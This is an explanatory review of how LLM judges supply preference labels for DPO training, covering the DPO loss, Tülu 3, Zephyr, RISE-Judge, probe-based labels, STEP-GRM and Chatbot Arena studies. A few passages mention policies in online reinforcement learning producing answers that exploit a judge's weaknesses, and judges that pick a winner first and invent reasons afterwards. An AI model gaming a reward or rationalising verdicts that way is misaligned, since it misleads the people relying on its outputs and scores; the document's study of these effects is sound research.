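# LLM Judges as a Source of Preference Labels, and Whether Better Judges Train Better Models with DPO

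## How a judge's verdicts become DPO training data

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then train it on preferences, which are judgments that one answer to a prompt is better than another. People originally made these judgments, but paying them to compare hundreds of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers now often use another language model instead.

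That second model is the *LLM judge*, a language model that compares or scores other models' answers. Its choice or score for one item is its *verdict*, and the model in training is the *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as using the probability that an AI prefers one answer in place of the probability that a person does. These probabilities can differ. Some of the judge's information is also lost in the steps between its verdicts and the policy's weights, so a judge that makes fewer mistakes may not train a better policy.

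Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. The only data it needs is a file of *preference pairs*, each containing a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.

### One prompt, start to finish

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) is a convenient example because it gives an unusually complete recipe for a family of open models. The recipe can be illustrated with the prompt "Explain in three sentences why the sky is blue."

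1. Four models, drawn at random from a large pool, each write an answer.
2. The judge, GPT-4o, rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Suppose the four averages come out at 4.75, 4.25, 3.0 and 2.25.
3. The answer with 4.75 becomes the chosen one. A random draw among the other three picks the rejected one.
4. The prompt and these two answers go into the training file. The scores stay behind.

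The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained on 271,409 such pairs, which took ten hours on eight GPUs.

The random draw in step 3 looks odd, since the judge has already identified the worst answer. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used the same rule and gave their reasons: it keeps the rejected answers diverse and makes the training task harder. It also means that the 4.75 answer may meet the 4.25 answer or the 2.25 answer, and the resulting label is identical in both cases. (Later recipes dropped the random draw and deliberately took the worst answer.)

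Where the answers come from matters too. Answers sampled from the policy itself, or from its immediate starting point, are *on-policy data*. Rafailov and colleagues had in mind pairs in which both answers come from the model about to be trained. If the answers come from elsewhere, they advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. Tülu 3's initial pool combined 96,911 pairs written entirely by other models with 19,444 in which one of the two answers came from the policy's own starting point.

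### Comparing and scoring

A judge can give verdicts in two formats. In *pairwise* judging, it reads two answers together and picks the better one. In *pointwise* judging, it scores each answer separately, and the developer then compares the scores.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a pairwise procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their prompt contains instructions, the text, two candidate answers and the ending "Preferred Response=". They take the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and normalise them into a *soft label*, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, which records the strength of the judge's preference as well as its direction. Because the order of the answers can affect the result, they run each pair twice with the answers swapped and average the results. They also found that having the judge write out its reasoning first consistently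 brought its labels closer to people's.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) had used a similar format a year earlier, a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B). The question included one of sixteen written principles, picked at random, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response.

Pointwise judging takes fewer judgments when there are many answers. Four answers need four scores, but comparing every pair takes six comparisons, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders. Eight answers need eight scores, or fifty-six comparisons in both orders. But a judge that scores answers in isolation may apply a different standard each time. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt at once and collected a separate score for each. A reward model trained with these joint scores matched human preferences 65.2%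 of the time on one held-out dataset, compared with 62.0% for a version trained with overall scores that GPT-4 had given to one answer at a time. The joint scores also split quality into four aspects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the answers together.

A judge can be a large general-purpose model working from a prompt, but developers also train specialised judges, often by teaching a model of 7 to 33 billion parameters to reproduce a stronger model's verdicts. According to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), one specialised judge, SFR-Judge, was itself trained with DPO on 680,000 preference pairs. Developers can therefore get a better judge by paying for a bigger model or by training a specialised one.

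### The DPO loss

For one preference pair, the quantity that DPO training pushes down is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and the full loss is the average over all pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (w for win, l for lose). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same thing for the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it was before DPO began. The *log-ratio* $h(y)$ therefore records how far training has raised or lowered an answer's log-probability. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer sets. The quantity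 that goes into $\sigma$, $\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$, is the *margin*. It grows when the policy raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference, by more than it raises the rejected one's.

The formula comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first train a *reward model*, a model that gives an answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$ standing for preference. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, and fit the scores to the labelled pairs. The policy then trains to earn high scores while paying a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

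$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved. Without it, training could shift the policy toward unusual answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

The optimal policy for this problem can be written exactly. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model. With a smaller $\beta$, the same score difference changes this ratio more.

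Rafailov and colleagues ran the solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it cancels out of the loss. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their scores. The result is the ordinary reward-model loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

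Some numbers help. At the start, policy and reference are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Now suppose that after some training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 4 relative to the reference and the rejected answer's has fallen by 6. In plain probabilities, the chosen answer is about 55 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 400 times less likely. (These are long answers, whose probabilities were minute to begin with.) The margin is

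$$0.1 \times (4 - (-6)) = 1.0$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.0) = 0.313$.

Each pair's gradient updates the model to raise the chosen answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.269 once the margin reaches 1.0, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly by that margin has about half its initial effect. A pair that the policy orders incorrectly gets a factor above 0.5.

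The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 12, the margin would again be 1.0, although both answers would have become less likely. The loss also never reaches zero, and a wider margin always lowers it further. Taken literally, a judge that always returns the same verdict on a pair corresponds to an infinite difference in score. In practice, developers stop training early. Zephyr's final model made three passes over its data with $\beta = 0.1$, and Tülu 3 made one, using a variant of the loss that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length.

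### Which answer won, and by how much

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that during DPO training, the model receives only the prompt and the paired answers. In the blue-sky example, the loss doesn't reflect whether the judge's 4.75 beat a 4.25 or a 2.25. The scores affect training only indirectly, by determining which answers make up the pair. They are then discarded, along with any sign of how sure the judge was.

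In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers throughout training, and the scores those answers receive drive the next update. The long-standing algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which typically takes its scores from a reward model and limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group.

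An LLM judge can be used here in two ways. Its labels can train the reward model, as in Constitutional AI, or its score can serve directly as the reward. Lee and colleagues tested the direct version. Their judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge's score between 0 and 1 for open-ended chat prompts, within a modified GRPO. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the group mean is 0.6, and the answers receive advantages of +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. If the top score were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the best answer's advantage would fall by half, to 0.15, but a DPO label built from the four scores would not change.

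A judge that ranks answers correctly but spaces its scores arbitrarily produces the same DPO labels as a perfectly calibrated judge, though quite different GRPO updates. DPO labels discard the spacing between scores, and there is some evidence that this information is useful. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard labels of 0 and 1. However, they used the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, so their result is not direct evidence about DPO, where hard labels are standard.

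The other difference is that in DPO the judge finishes labeling before training begins. In online reinforcement learning, the judge, or a reward model built from its labels, keeps scoring answers shaped by earlier rewards, including answers that happen to exploit its weaknesses. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as off-policy because its dataset stays fixed, and GRPO as on-policy because its samples come from the current policy. A DPO dataset can still contain on-policy data in the sense used above if the answers came from the model that DPO starts from. Much of the research on judge quality comes from the online setting, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying it to DPO.

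### What "better" means for a judge and for a policy

Researchers usually measure a judge by *judge accuracy*, the share of pairs on which its verdict matches a reference label. This *gold label* may come from people or from a stronger model. Guessing gives 50%. Lee and colleagues first round each soft label to a choice of one response, so a 0.6 to 0.4 split counts the same as near certainty. Bai and colleagues tested their judges on 221 comparisons, found that models could get well over 90% of them right, and wrote 217 harder ones.

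The best-known public test of judges and reward models is RewardBench, released in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The items cover ordinary chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. A judge or reward model scores a point when it ranks the better answer higher. In research papers, a "better" judge is generally one that scores higher on RewardBench or a similar test.

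For the policy there are two customary yardsticks. One is an average over tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions. The other is a chat benchmark, and here a language model does the grading:

| Benchmark | What the policy answers | How the grading works |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Two-turn questions in eight areas | GPT-4 rates each turn from 1 to 10 |
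| AlpacaEval | 805 single questions, mostly about helpfulness | GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older model, giving a win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | The same questions | The opponent is GPT-4 Turbo; a length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's leaning towards long answers |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts taken from real users | A strong model compares each answer with a fixed baseline's, giving a win rate |
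| AlignBench | Questions in Chinese across eight categories | A judge model rates answers from 1 to 10 with a reference answer at hand |

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), cites Meta-Rewarding, a method in which one model writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments to produce preference pairs for DPO. The model's reported win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard.

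*Transfer* means that improving the judge also improves the policy trained on its labels. Measuring it requires evaluating both the judge and the policy. Chat benchmarks use a second judge to evaluate the policy, and that judge may share the first one's biases.

### From Constitutional AI to the present

AI feedback was first used with reinforcement learning, before DPO existed. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model produce all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. They trained a reward model on the combined data, then trained the policy against that reward model. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than models trained on human labels alone. However, overtrained policies tended to append phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers.

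Lee and colleagues then compared AI labels directly with human labels, again using reinforcement learning. On summarisation, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. When raters compared the two policies with each other, they preferred each equally often. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels.

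UltraFeedback made such data public in 2023. It has 63,967 prompts, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 models and scored by GPT-4. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on it and then ran PPO. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained with DPO on preference pairs made from the same scores, in a few hours on 16 GPUs. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times its size and was trained on human feedback. GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's data and graded the benchmark, which tilts the comparison somewhat in Zephyr's favour. Even so, the result showed that a small team could do without human labels or reinforcement learning.

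In 2024, Tülu 3 used this recipe with a newer judge, newer answers and several times as many pairs. It followed DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For the general chat models in Olmo 3, from the same institute, GPT-4.1 labels part of the DPO data. The remaining pairs set a large model's answer against a small model's, with no judge involved. In the reinforcement learning that follows, Qwen3 32B acts as the judge and supplies the chat rewards.

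The evidence of continued use is more scattered for 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), an October study on detecting training data, describes modern post-training as a combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models. These general descriptions are weaker evidence than an actual recipe. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), from November, does provide a small recipe, with a judge pipeline, 382 preference pairs with soft labels, and a DPO training set of 240 pairs.

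The practices of the leading commercial laboratories are harder to establish. Lambert and colleagues checked the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in November 2024 and found that none of its top 50 models had public post-training data. Most testable evidence about judges and DPO therefore comes from open models, usually with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

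## The view that a more accurate judge trains a better model

In a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs with fixed answers, a judge only decides which answer in each pair is labelled as chosen. A judge that agrees with the gold labels 80% of the time reverses 2,000 pairs, and on each of those DPO pushes the policy towards the worse answer. A judge with 90% accuracy reverses 1,000. If nothing else differs, the second judge's labels should train a better policy, and a perfect judge's labels should work exactly as well as the gold ones.

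This argument for paying for a better judge seems sound, but it assumes that nothing else differs. Judges often choose which answers go into a pair as well as labelling them, and their accuracy is usually measured on a benchmark whose answers may look little like the policy's. Four experiments test the view. All of them train the policy with DPO, so the evidence doesn't depend on findings from online reinforcement learning carrying over to DPO.

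### RISE-Judge against GPT-4o

Papers that introduce a new judge tend to report only its benchmark score. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, also used their judge to label DPO data and compared it with GPT-4o as a labeller.

Their judge, RISE-Judge, has 32 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model with no post-training. The raw material was existing preference data with gold labels, including many mathematics solutions. GPT-4o compared each pair of answers step by step, once in each order, and the outcome decided how RISE-Judge would learn from that pair:

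1. Where GPT-4o picked the gold answer in both orders, RISE-Judge learned to imitate its written analysis through SFT.
2. Where GPT-4o chose wrongly or changed its verdict with the order, the partly trained RISE-Judge wrote six analyses of its own. Those that reached the gold answer became chosen, those that missed it became rejected, and RISE-Judge trained on these pairs with DPO.

Each stage used about 20,000 examples, and most of the improvement came from DPO. After SFT alone, the model scored 87.7 on RewardBench, barely above the 87.0 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. After both stages it scored 92.7, against 86.7 for GPT-4o. The model could surpass GPT-4o, its teacher, because the DPO stage consisted of the questions GPT-4o had failed, with gold labels to correct its errors.

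To test the labels, Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from an in-house policy. The judge ran a knockout tournament among them, and the two best and two worst answers became the training pairs. A knockout magnifies differences in accuracy. Suppose the best answer must win four rounds. A judge that calls each match correctly 86.7% of the time lets it through with probability 0.867⁴, or 0.57. At 92.7% the figure is 0.74. (Both judges would really do worse than this, because 16 answers from one model are harder to tell apart than RewardBench's pairs.)

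GPT-4o then graded the policies on AlignBench, the Chinese chat benchmark:

| Labels used for DPO | Reasoning | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE-Judge | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

Two headings in the published table seem to be swapped, since the column headed "Reas." holds the mean of the other two columns. The version above puts reasoning first and the average last.

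RISE-Judge's labels have an overall advantage of 0.11 points out of 10. With the corrected headings, nearly all of it comes from reasoning. RISE-Judge also had its biggest lead on RewardBench in reasoning, 98.8 to 86.6, while the two judges were half a point apart on ordinary chat. If the advantage were due to chance, there would be no particular reason for it to appear in the same category as the RewardBench lead, so this pattern is better evidence for transfer than the average is.

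This evidence is still weak. The comparison uses one policy, which outsiders cannot examine, and two judges that differ in much more than accuracy. Yu and colleagues report one score per policy and no repeated runs, so readers cannot tell whether 0.11 exceeds the normal variation between runs. In addition, about 60% of RISE-Judge's training instructions were in Chinese, which may have helped it on Chinese answers in a way that RewardBench, an English test, would not measure. Grading by a model related to the labeller is usually circular, but that is less of a problem here because the grader, GPT-4o, also supplied the labels that lost.

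### The same pairs with better labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) came much closer to the ideal experiment in *Opening LLM Judges*, although they began with a different question. They asked whether a judge that picks the wrong answer lacks the information it needed, or has that information but loses it before reaching a verdict.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. The verdict comes from the last layer only. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict the gold label from the activations, while the judge itself stays unchanged. Mukherjee and Sitaram build theirs as follows:

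1. Run the judge on a pair in both orders and save the activations at the point where it is about to state its verdict.
2. Apply the judge's own output step to every layer's activations, as if each layer were the last. This technique, the *logit lens*, gives a provisional verdict per layer.
3. Average over the two orders.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the provisional verdicts. It has one weight per layer and a constant, so a judge with 40 layers needs 41 numbers.

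The test used 50 judges and the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The judges' own verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The probe reached 75.8%, and a richer version that reads the activations directly reached 84.6%.

Picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark, so the probe might have learned only that rule. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed everything that length and other surface features could explain and fitted the richer probe again. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels, so some of the signal doesn't come from the features they measured. They also edited the activations of 41 judges and found that changes as early as the middle layers could flip the verdict. These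 layers therefore influence the verdict, but the judge may not use the same information as the probe.

The probe is best understood as a correction for one kind of question, and fitting it requires human labels. Over eight benchmarks it beat the judges' raw verdicts by 11.7 points on average, but the gains were concentrated where length predicted the label. On two benchmarks where length did not predict the label, averaging the verdict over both orders of the responses worked slightly better. A probe fitted to LLMBar also failed on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench.

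That narrowness doesn't matter much for the DPO experiment. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled one pool of pairs in three ways, using the judge's verdict, the probe and the gold label. They then trained small policies on each version and measured their accuracy on held-out pairs with gold labels.

| Pool and judge size | Policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
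| LLMBar, 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

Gold labels always beat probe labels, and probe labels always beat verdicts. Every column uses the same pairs, so only the labels or chance can explain the differences. This is the clearest evidence for the view that a more accurate judge trains a better model.

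However, the scores measure how well the policy ranks existing answers and don't directly measure what it writes. A DPO policy can rank two answers by their log-ratios $h(y)$, and it can get better at this without writing noticeably better answers.

Length makes the problem worse. A classifier that uses only length scores about 80% on LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2. The policies trained on gold labels score 82.5% and 86.3% on LLMBar and about 96% on RewardBench 2, so they could have reached most of that accuracy by learning which length tends to win. Mukherjee and Sitaram controlled for length when they tested the probe, but they labelled the DPO pool with the ordinary version. The policy clearly learned something from better labels, but it may have been largely a rule about length, which would do little to make its answers more useful.

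The large LLMBar gain also depends on how inaccurate the judge's labels were. The judge agreed with the gold labels on 53% of that pool, so the first policy trained on nearly random labels. With 80 test items, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so that policy's score of 0.463 is indistinguishable from guessing, but the rise to 0.787 is far too large to be sampling error.

On RewardBench 2 the gains are between one and three points. Mukherjee and Sitaram count the last row as a tie because its 0.011 advantage disappeared in a second run of the same configuration. The identical advantage in the row above therefore deserves little confidence.

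They also varied the size of the RewardBench 2 pool for the 3B policy. With 512 pairs, probe labels gave 0.951 and verdict labels gave 0.923. Verdict labels still gave 0.923 with all 1,387 pairs, so collecting more of them did not make up for their lower quality.

### Eight label sources, one policy

Ranking answers is a poor substitute for writing them, so the next comparison matters despite its untidy design. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, introduced STEP-GRM, a judge that writes a list of criteria for each prompt, compares the two answers on every criterion and then gives a verdict. They were worried about judges that choose a winner first and then generate reasons to justify it. When they rewarded a judge only for correct final verdicts, its verdicts improved but its judgments on individual criteria got worse, with accuracy falling from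 58.6% to 54.3% on a test with human feedback.

Their remedy was to have a separate model judge each criterion without seeing the overall verdict, and to reward STEP-GRM for agreeing with it. STEP-GRM also learned from reference lists of criteria during training. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8%. (Chen and colleagues trained the judge itself with GRPO, but the policies it labelled for used DPO.)

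They then compared eight sources of preference labels for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table below, RM-Bench tests whether a judge prefers correct content to polished style. The last column is the average of the Arena-Hard, raw AlpacaEval and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, so AlpacaEval counts twice.

| Source of labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
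|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 51.3 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Plain LLM judge | – | – | 51.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 |
| UltraFeedback-style scores | – | – | 52.8 | 38.7 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 67.7 | 50.8 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
| Checklists (RLCF) | – | – | 54.6 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | 85.3 | 74.0 | 53.3 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 70.0 | 52.9 | 41.3 | 47.1 |
| Skywork, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 41.5 | 47.1 |
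| STEP-GRM, 8B | 87.2 | 75.7 | 56.6 | 42.1 | 48.8 |

Every row in the table started from the same model, but more than the labeller changed from row to row. The 11-point spread is therefore weaker evidence that the labeller matters than it first appears.

Chen and colleagues took their set-up from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, every method used the same collection of real user prompts, two sampled answers per prompt and nearly identical DPO settings. But each reward model kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference between its two scores, and the checklist method kept its own 40% by a similar rule. The policies therefore trained on different pairs. STEP-GRM returns a choice instead of a score, so it probably needed a different selection rule.

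Five of the eight sources also have exactly the scores that Viswanathan and colleagues published, so Chen and colleagues seem to have copied those rows instead of repeating the runs. RubricRM's raw AlpacaEval score of 47.0 matches one in *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The two STEP-GRM policies are therefore probably the only new ones, and a different team trained and graded them. Chen and colleagues also mislabel the plain judge as GPT-4o. The matching row in Viswanathan and colleagues' paper comes from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the 37.7 shouldn't count against GPT-4o.

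Getting more accurate labels may not require a bigger judge. In the copied rows, the same 72-billion-parameter model produced the plain scores, the UltraFeedback-style scores and the checklist scores (with some help from checking programs), and the policies trained on them averaged 37.7, 41.7 and 42.6. The policy trained on the plain scores ended up worse than before training. In Viswanathan and colleagues' example of what went wrong, the plain judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and to a garbled string in several languages, while the checklist version of the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0.

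Among Chen and colleagues' own runs, I would most trust the comparison between the two sizes of STEP-GRM, which the same team trained with the same method. The larger one scores about two points higher on each judge benchmark, and the policy trained on its labels averages 1.9 points more, as the accuracy view predicts. But the comparison rests on one policy per judge, and on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points. Chen and colleagues also did not train a policy on labels from the judge they had rewarded only for final verdicts, which would have tested their main idea directly.

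Across the other rows, a higher RewardBench score does not guarantee a better policy. ArmoRM ranks second on RewardBench but produces the weakest policy of the five judges with scores. Chat benchmarks also measure only part of a policy's quality. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments, Skywork's labels raised both chat scores but lowered the average on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, from 77.3 to 76.0.

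Accuracy in the relevant subject may matter more than overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues used three judges to label DPO data for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The policy scored 21.6 before DPO, 22.5 with labels from ArmoRM, 22.7 with labels from a reasoning judge called RM-R1, and 23.8 with labels from a version of RubricRM that they had trained on science-related data. The differences are small, but the specialist judge produced a better policy than the judge with the higher general score.

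### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Language models graded the policies in both chat comparisons so far. An older study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), used human graders to examine which measurements of a reward model predict how good a policy it will train. Reward models can label DPO data in the same way as an LLM judge.

Frick and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had nine reward models score them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a random place in the ranking, which was the same for every reward model. After DPO, they put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024 they collected 12,190 votes, including votes on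 comparisons with three unmodified Llama models.

| Reward model that labelled the data | Agreement with human votes (%) | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| *None (before DPO)* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
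| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |

The middle column is accuracy on about 16,000 earlier votes from the same site. It predicted the final scores better than any other measure Frick and colleagues calculated from those votes. Their test of whether a reward model could put 20 well-known chat models in the right order overall had almost no predictive value.

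The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked the 20 models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it had the lowest accuracy of the nine judges on individual pairs, and the policy trained on its labels finished near the bottom. That result fits DPO's loss, which compares one pair of answers at a time.

A reward model's performance on its weaker prompt categories predicted the outcome even better, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. They also found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome among these top models.

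The correlation between the two columns above is about 0.71, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, the correlation drops to about 0.28. Frick and some co-authors had helped to build Athene, though voters could not have known which policy was which. OffsetBias also fits the pattern poorly, because it trained the fourth-best policy even though its accuracy was slightly below the 59.8% achieved by always preferring the longer answer.

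The rankings also differ between experiments. The same Skywork model ranked near the bottom here, below ArmoRM, but near the top in Chen and colleagues' table, above ArmoRM. The two studies used different starting policies, pairs and graders, and any of these could explain the difference. A judge does not seem to have a fixed value as a labeller that one accuracy score could capture.

### How large a difference in accuracy it takes

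The experiments use different scales, but setting the gaps side by side gives a rough sense of proportion.

| Comparison | Gap in judge or label quality | Gap between the policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and RISE-Judge | 6.0 points on RewardBench | 0.11 out of 10 on AlignBench |
| Verdict and probe, LLMBar | Around 20 points or more of label accuracy | 15 to 32 points of ranking accuracy |
| Verdict and probe, RewardBench 2 | About 16 to 22 points, averaged over 50 judges | 1 to 3 points of ranking accuracy |
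| STEP-GRM 4B and 8B | Just under 2 points on each judge benchmark | 1.9 points of average win rate |
| Least and most accurate of nine reward models | 9.9 points of agreement with human votes | 43 Arena points, or about a 56% win rate |

The two rows for the probe are the most informative. A broadly similar gap in label quality made a huge difference on LLMBar and a barely visible one on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 figure is an average over many judges, though, and the two that labelled the DPO pool may have been more accurate than that average. The weaker labels were close to random only on LLMBar. Once most labels are right, the policy seems able to learn the general pattern despite many individual mistakes, and correcting some of them adds less.

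The Arena data allow a cruder estimate of how much more accurate a judge must be to produce a measurably better policy. A straight line fitted to the nine reward models rises about four Arena points for each point of accuracy. Each score has a margin of error of nine or ten points either way, so two policies need to be about 13 points apart before the votes can separate them reliably. That corresponds to roughly three points of accuracy, though the models scatter around the line, so the figure is only approximate. By this standard, a one-point lead on a judge leaderboard is no reason to expect a measurably better policy, but replacing a judge that is close to guessing on the prompts in question very probably is one.

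In every experiment except the probe experiment, changing the judge also changed which pairs the model trained on. GPT-4o and RISE-Judge could choose different tournament winners, Viswanathan and colleagues' reward models each discarded a different 60% of the pairs, and Frick and colleagues' nine reward models each picked a best answer out of 16. Some of the apparent benefit of accurate labels may therefore come from better pairs.

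## The view that the response pairs matter more than the judge

One way to separate a judge's accuracy from its choice of pairs is to keep the answers fixed and change only the judge. Lambert and colleagues came close to this when picking a judge for Tülu 3. They randomly sampled 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with their existing answers, had five models judge those answers, and trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels.

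| Judge | Average of 12 scores | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 74.8 |

The best and worst policies are 0.7 points apart. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o largely because it was cheap, fast and easy to use. Other decisions mattered far more. In a separate experiment on UltraFeedback, they raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3 by making one pass over the data instead of three.

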